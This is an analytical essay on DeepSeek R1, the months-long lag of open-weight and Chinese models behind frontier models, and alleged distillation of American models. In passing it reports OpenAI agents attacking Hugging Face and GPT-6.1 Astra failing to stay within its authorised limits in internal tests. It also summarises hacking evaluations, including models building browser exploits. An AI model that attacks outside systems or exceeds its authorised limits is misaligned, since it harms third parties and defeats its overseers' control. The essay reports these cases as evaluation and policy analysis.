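R1 starts from V3's base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The experimental one, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above their group's average.

Because DeepSeek compared answers within a group, it didn't need to train a second large network to judge them, as older methods require. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.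 Most of the 800,000 examples were correct solutions by an earlier version of the model.

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts it at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Guo and colleagues break it down into $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 to create training examples and $82,000 for R1, again at $2 a chip-hour. The final training runs for V3 and R1 therefore cost about $5.9 million together. The R1 figure excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

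R1's main competitor was OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had released as a preview in September 2024, four months before R1. DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 17 version of o1, which was about a month older than R1.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
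| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answer. It trailed o1 in science and code editing, and was far behind in recalling facts, which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems does little to improve. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so test conditions may have differed. DeepSeek published no full comparison with o1-preview, but it reported that V3 had already beaten o1-preview on MATH-500, and R1 scored 7 points higher than V3.

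R1 had caught up on the tasks where reinforcement learning was easiest to apply. On repairing software, R1 and o1 were level, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 50.8 without this kind of reasoning. Guo and colleagues explain that R1 had little reinforcement learning on software problems because checking each answer takes so long. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines.

The best outside evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for writing style. Most people could not have told from a short conversation with R1 that its developer had only a fraction of OpenAI's chips.

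### Whether a few months behind counts as arriving

The same results also support the opposite of Amodei's conclusion. A developer with much less compute had come within months of the leaders, and within weeks on some tasks. For most users, a gap this small hardly matters. RAND puts the price of using R1 at 4 percent of o1's, although it suspects that DeepSeek's profit margins were thin. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times.

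Amodei's reply that the frontier keeps moving is a good answer to the claim that chips no longer matter, but a weaker one for a company that wants help with mathematics or programming today, or for a government worried about who can obtain a given ability. For them, the only practical difference between a frontier model and one that costs several times less to train may be a delay of 7 to 10 months.

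The two sides also disagree about whether R1's near-tie with o1 would last.

### The crossover point

Amodei attributed the tie to a "crossover point", a short period when reinforcement learning was still cheap for everyone and several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model.

Eight months before DeepSeek published the cost, Amodei wrote that R1 was probably very cheap to produce once V3 existed. DeepSeek's figures support him, since R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME for $202,000. His condition that V3 already existed also mattered. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and note that V3's training text was rich in mathematics and code. The $202,000 was enough only because DeepSeek had already spent $5.3 million on pretraining.

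A commenter on the *LessWrong* post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* found it strange that Amodei's essay never mentions R1-Zero, arguably DeepSeek's most important result. The commenter asked whether the big companies already knew that reinforcement learning could work without human examples or whether Amodei was playing the discovery down. Outsiders can't tell, but DeepSeek published the method, so any developer with a strong base model could try it after January 2025.

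Amodei predicted that the tie would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the new scaling curve. He gave no date, but the prediction can still be tested. It fails if developers that spend only a few million dollars on reinforcement learning keep matching the leaders' new reasoning models within a month or two, even after the leaders have spent hundreds of millions. A follower that catches up by spending hundreds of millions itself would not count against it.

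## Low-cost models since DeepSeek and the lag measured in months

Amodei was right that DeepSeek's tie with OpenAI would soon end. OpenAI released o3, its next full reasoning model, on April 16, 2025, less than three months after R1 matched o1. o3 scores 147.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. DeepSeek updated R1 six weeks later, but the new version reached only 142.2, about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February. Both scores come from a table comparing open and closed models that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

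Other developers have since claimed to match the frontier at low cost, and some of their claims were stronger than DeepSeek's.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and its $4.6 million

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis tested the model as a customer service agent that has to use software tools to solve a caller's problem. Kimi scored 93 percent, the highest score the company had measured, according to a statement that Willison quotes.

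Kimi trailed the leaders overall. Its ECI score is 145.6, slightly below o3's, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, scores 150.0. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, twelve days after Kimi.

The cost is doubtful too. CNBC, citing one unnamed source, reported that training cost $4.6 million. Willison quotes CNBC as giving that figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* gives it for "the Kimi K2 model", which could mean the earlier model that Moonshot trained further. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the number was not official and the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments.

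Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the earlier Kimi K2 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ in total for Kimi K2 Thinking. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, that compute would cost about $5 million and $7 million respectively. The $4.6 million figure is therefore plausible as the final-run cost of the earlier model and a little low for Kimi K2 Thinking, but it can't cover everything Moonshot spent on development.

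### The models of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own tests, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran different tests and found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In CAISI (2026), V4 Pro scored 90 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 91 for Opus 4.6, and beat Opus on all three mathematics tests. But it scored 44 percent against Opus's 60 on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46 against 63 on abstract reasoning.

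GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month, was further ahead. It scores 1,260 points in CAISI's statistical model and V4 Pro scores 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on July 16. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to lead the coding leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week later, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached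 28.5. K3 also tried to build attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did for 20 flaws on average.

K3 may still have been good enough for much paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, but that K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. I think this change matters more than the Arena ranking, because a customer who needs one of those tasks done has a real alternative to the leaders.

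SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi said in September that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for K3. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at the time.

Moonshot came much closer on October 23 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a further post-trained version of K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. (Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by November 4.)

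Five weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and K3.1 Pro had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of this reversal came from changes Artificial Analysis had made to the tests in its index, including how it treats a model's tendency to make things up. These changes lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 8 points, though the model had not become any worse. Working out how much of the wider gap came from better rivals would require scores for the older American models on the new version of the index.

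| Model | Release | Training cost | Closest approach to the frontier | Who measured it | How long or how far it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | $4.6M, unofficial | Highest score on one customer-service test | Artificial Analysis | Behind GPT-5 overall at release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | No confirmed figure | Level with models two months old | DeepSeek | CAISI found it eight months behind |
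| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No confirmed figure | First on a coding leaderboard | Arena's users | Well behind on hacking a week later |
| GLM-5.3 | By August 2026 | No confirmed figure | Able to do many of the leaders' paid tasks | Cloutier and colleagues | Six to seven months behind on hacking in October |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | No confirmed figure | 46.3 points when leaders had 53 | Xiaomi | Never level |
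| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | No confirmed figure | Ahead of OpenAI and Google, 3 points behind Anthropic | Artificial Analysis | Five weeks at most |

None of these models matched the best available model on a broad independent measure. They reached parity only in part, as when Kimi K2 Thinking led on a single test, or briefly, as when K3.1 Pro passed two of the three leading American developers.

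K3.1 Pro is still awkward for Amodei's account, because it passed GPT-6 Astra seven weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. This would count against his prediction if Moonshot had spent only a few million dollars on reinforcement learning, but it would fit if Moonshot had spent hundreds of millions. Moonshot does not seem to have said how much it spent on K3.1 Pro's post-training, and the leading labs keep their spending on that stage secret.

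### Nine days at the top of ARC-AGI-2

A developer can also lead a ranking without training a large model. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. On February 3, 2026, a system by Johan Land took first place with 72.9 percent. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then less than two months old, and combined several approaches to each puzzle. It cost about $39 per puzzle to run.

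Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent.

One person had briefly reached the frontier on this test for a sum that many individuals could afford. But $39 is a running cost, and the system worked only because OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-5.2. Land's achievement therefore tells us little about the cost of training a rival. The models of 2026 that did come from cheaper rivals were much weaker here, since V4 Pro scored 46 percent in CAISI's tests, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5. (CAISI averages the puzzles differently from the official ranking, so its scores are not directly comparable with Land's.)

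### Why one model can have five different lags

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out on June 16, 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and several groups tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes independent results and Z.ai's own claim about coding. UK AISI tested the model on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index.

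| Source of the comparison | What it compares | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding, by its own account | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

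All five lags are for the same model on the same day. The lag grows as the tests become longer or harder for the developer to prepare for. CAISI disputes Z.ai's claim with results from PortBench, a test Z.ai could not have trained for, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

A model 3.4 months behind can also be well below the top. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The leaders had gained 9 points while GLM-5.2 caught up to their earlier level.

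For the short tasks, UK AISI gives each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. It then finds the closed model with the most similar success rate and counts the months between the two release dates. For the long tasks, each model tries to get through a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the institute compares how far each one gets over ten runs.

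From these tests, UK AISI concludes that open models are 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, though the improvement may be real. On the long attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not a leader in hacking even when new. On the short tasks, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets the results as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make it five to eight months behind.

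UK AISI also warns of a bias in the other direction. It probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It gives less weight to the long attacks because it has only a few of them and because a model with the hacking skill may still stall for lack of planning ability.

### How Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag in general ability, as measured by ECI. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. That date was four months earlier on average. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

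The average lag depends heavily on how "not clearly better" is defined. ECI scores have wide margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the model's central score had to be higher instead, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

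Alibaba's Qwen3-235B illustrates the difference. The July 2025 version scores 145.8, just under o3's 147.3 and well within the margin of error. Under the generous rule, it probably caught up with o3 in about three months. Kimi K2.5 passed o3's central score only in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

The lag is also ambiguous because leading models improve in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, above the then eight-month-old GPT-5 but below the then five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, the model it beat, and five if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier passed its level. Epoch AI counts in the second way, and CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 is closer to the first. This difference in method explains part of the apparent conflict between estimates of four and eight months.

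The gap in points suggests a longer lag than four months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. The frontier took eight and a half months to rise from GPT-5's 150.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

I don't think the change from three months to four is evidence that open models are falling further behind. The difference is small compared with the effect of the 5 percent rule, and the scale has also changed. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a 7-point gap as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart.

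### Tests that developers can prepare for

Epoch AI thinks four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag, partly because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. These models do worse on tests with unpublished questions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate would give eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. But to keep private test questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers' own services, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

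CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on hardware it controlled, and it checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. That answers the suspicion that an American agency selected whichever results showed a growing American lead, though benchmarks chosen in advance can still favour one side. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda and points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI finds a widening one.

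Both could be accurate. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. In mathematics, V4 Pro scores 96 and 97 percent, too near the maximum for the tests to still measure a gap. The American lead comes from the other fields, and a different mix of tests would make it larger or smaller.

WeirdML, an older private test made up of unusual machine-learning tasks, suggests that the lag depends on what the leaders have just done. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on this test. R1 then appeared only four months after o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. This shorter lag fits Amodei's crossover point, when a new kind of training was still cheap. An average over several years mixes such short lags with much longer ones.

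| Source | Period or model | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models, general | 3 months |
| UK AISI | Open models of January to September 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Chinese and American models, general | 8 months |
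| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April to June 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Chinese and American models, general | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

The last two rows, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are the most recent measurements in the table. They suggest that the lag did not keep shrinking after the summer, but they can't show that it grew, because Epoch AI's hacking index uses different tests from UK AISI's. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and most later estimates fall in that range. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months if limits on chips and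 distillation tighten.

A six-month lag behind closed models can be too short for some purposes, such as preparing defenses against cyberattacks. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, at about $1,000 per attack. It succeeded for six releases of the browser.

### Open, Chinese and cheap

None of these measurements sorts models by cost, so they are weaker evidence about low-cost developers than they appear. Epoch AI and UK AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The best open models of 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons often involve the same few models, but "open-weight" and "Chinese" are different categories.

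OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open American model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a closed Chinese model, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was open but expensive to train, at 31 million chip-hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed when Artificial Analysis tested it.

It is also unclear whether the newest Chinese models count as low-cost. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is more than four times the size of V3. Training compute depends more on the number of parameters used for each token, but a model this size is unlikely to have cost only $6 million. Z.ai went public in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, so it could raise far more money than it had spent on its earlier models.

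Prices have moved in both directions. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It also used 150 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 87 million, so a task can cost more than the price per token suggests.

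### What the difference in compute would predict

In the simple leader-follower model, a follower's lag depends on how much less compute it has and on how quickly compute grows and methods improve. We can compare the predicted lag with the actual lag for two of Moonshot's models, because Epoch AI has estimated their training compute and, much less confidently, that of GPT-5. The table assumes that leaders' compute grows fivefold a year. We measure the actual lag from the release of the first model in Epoch AI's table that scored higher than the Moonshot model.

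| Follower | GPT-5's compute relative to the follower's | Predicted lag if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 20-fold | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 times | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months | About 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 times | 11 months | 7 months | 6 months | About 6 months |

Moonshot was closer to the frontier than we would expect from its compute, unless methods were improving very fast. If we use the slower growth in compute that fits most of the best models after GPT-4, about 1.55-fold a year, the predicted lag for Kimi K2 Thinking is 10 to 22 months, and even the fastest rate of efficiency growth does not explain why its actual lag was so short.

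Moonshot may have had better methods than the average follower, or it may have tuned its models to the benchmarks. It could also have learned from stronger models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Any of these would shorten the measured lag, and the compute figures are not enough to distinguish them.

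The measured lag also depends on which leading model is used for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Even if efficiency grew 20-fold a year, a developer that far behind in compute should trail by at least a year. But Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored less than 2 points lower. A developer that makes up for weaker methods with more chips may be easier to catch, as Shah argued about an earlier xAI model.

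There is no comparable calculation for V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro or the Kimi K3 models, because there seem to be no reliable public estimates of both their compute and that of their closed rivals.

### Models the leaders held back

Every lag so far counts from one public release to another. A follower that has just finished a model has an obvious reason to release it quickly, while a leader may keep a finished model for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking came almost seven months after the release but more than ten months after the announcement. (The version that OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it sold.)

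The gap can be larger when restricted models are counted. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, but CAISI tested it against GLM-5.2. On the benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser's software, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5, the best public model in CAISI's comparison, scored 41, and Mythos Preview scored 57. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed Mythos Preview by almost twice as much as it trailed GPT-5.5. In rewriting software, however, Mythos Preview was only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, so counting restricted models does not always widen the gap much.

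For people without special access, the practical gap in hacking may be smaller than any of these tests show. CAISI and UK AISI tested American models with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, but the publicly sold versions have it on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A somewhat weaker model that attempts the task can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

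A pause in training has a different effect because it slows the leader's internal progress as well as its public releases. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. In the simple model, a two-week stop shortens a follower's lag by at most two weeks, which is too little to explain a measured change of several months. OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

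OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra probably mattered more for how the race looked in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the company had shelved the planned public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A few weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra, the strongest Astra model that OpenAI was willing to sell. OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 Astra by then, but nobody has published a score that would show how far ahead it was.

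## How far cheap catching-up depends on the leaders

A follower's low costs depend partly on what the leaders reveal or release. The follower may learn from a leader that something is possible, or use methods that the leader published or failed to keep secret. It may start from open weights instead of training a model from scratch. It may also train on a leader's outputs, though OpenAI prevented this with GPT-6.1 Astra by keeping the model to itself. Each kind of help removes a different cost, and not all of them can take a follower past the leader.

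### Knowing that it can be done and knowing how

A follower saves money by knowing that something is possible, and saves more by knowing the method. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are ten plausible ways to give a model a new ability, each costs $10 million to test, and there is an even chance that none of them works. If one does work, a leader spends an average of $55 million to find it. If none works, the leader spends $100 million testing them all. Since half of these searches fail, leaders spend an average of $155 million per success. Once a leader has succeeded, a follower knows that one of the ten ways works and can expect to spend $55 million finding it. If the method also leaks, the follower spends $10 million.

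OpenAI gave its rivals the first kind of help in September 2024, when it released o1-preview. It hid the model's reasoning and didn't publish the method, but it published graphs showing that mathematics scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 matched the full o1 in mathematics. Outsiders can't tell how much the graphs helped, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea.

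A follower can overtake the leader by using published methods, but not just by knowing that something is possible, because that knowledge covers only what the leader has already done. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers had published, and by March 2023 GPT-4 was ahead of anything Google offered. But overtaking Google was expensive. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

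Developers also have a lot left to work out after reading published methods. Z.ai could read everything DeepSeek and others had published, but it still spent about $189 million in a year on research compute, excluding final training runs. That was seven times what the final runs cost.

### Training on a leader's answers

Distillation removes much of the cost of producing good training examples. With a teacher that a developer can only reach over the internet, it works like this:

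1. The developer collects prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can see it.
3. It throws out bad answers. In mathematics and programming, software can check which ones are right.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.
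5. It often continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learns more than the teacher's final choice. If the teacher gives "car" a probability of 70 percent and "truck" 25 percent, the student learns that "truck" was a reasonable alternative. For each token, training reduces

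loss = −Σ p_teacher × ln p_student

where the sum runs over every token the teacher could have chosen. A customer normally sees only the chosen token, so the loss shrinks to −ln p_student for that one token. The original technique is therefore impossible through a commercial service, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter essay by Nathan Lambert. What people now call distillation is mostly training on text that a stronger model wrote.

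DistilBERT, the 2019 model that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. This was possible only because Google had already trained BERT, which served as DistilBERT's teacher. A developer that had to train both models would have used about 103 percent of BERT's training compute.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

The first attempts to copy ChatGPT this way were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, but they barely improved on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities that the copied answers didn't cover. Training on more of ChatGPT's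 answers helped little, but starting from a larger base model helped a lot.

Reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its working, changed this. DeepSeek took the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, mostly worked solutions, and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. The same base model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. For a model of this size, copying a stronger model worked better than reinforcement learning and took far less compute.

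The student models of 2023 were trained mostly on finished answers, while this one was trained on the steps that led to them. It also started from a much better base model, so the two results don't contradict each other. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek still concluded that going beyond the existing limits of AI might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem half the time, a developer that asks it each problem four times and keeps only the correct answers will have solutions to about 94 percent of the problems. The student then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. This requires a reliable way to check answers. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, although he believes Anthropic had trained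 it partly on Opus's outputs.

Distillation is less of a shortcut now that developers rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects explains that generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and that a teacher model can't do it for the student. The teacher can only give the student a better starting point or grade its attempts.

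Matthew Barnett argued in an essay for Epoch AI that distillation mostly has an access effect, while DeepSeek's changes to V3's architecture also have a strong performance effect. A leader has no better model to copy, but it can use V3's compact attention and its method of balancing work between experts, which Barnett expected to improve even the largest models. Leaders do distil from their own unreleased models to make their products cheaper to run, but they first have to pay to train the unreleased models.

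### What the American companies allege

In early 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). According to The News, OpenAI was more definite in a letter to a House of Representatives committee dated February 12, 2026, in which it alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

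In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, from September 2026, accuses seven Chinese developers and gives much higher counts. The last column of the table divides each of these later counts by the length of the period it covers.

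| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | n/a | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | n/a | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | n/a | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
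| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | n/a |
| SenseTime | n/a | No count | n/a |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says it traced the activity with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of staff, but outsiders can't inspect those records. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls and uses the allegations to argue for them.

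An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

The count for Alibaba has also changed. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September count is five times higher, for a period that overlaps the earlier one by about two months. Alibaba may have used Claude more in July, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed.

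The American government has endorsed the general charge. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reports. That judgment doesn't measure how much distillation improved their models.

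OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined to confirm that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, according to a headline in The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

### What the accused developers say

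DeepSeek gave its fullest answer while *Nature* was reviewing the R1 paper. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Scientific American* reported in September 2025. They acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. But other groups had since succeeded with similar methods, and he thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

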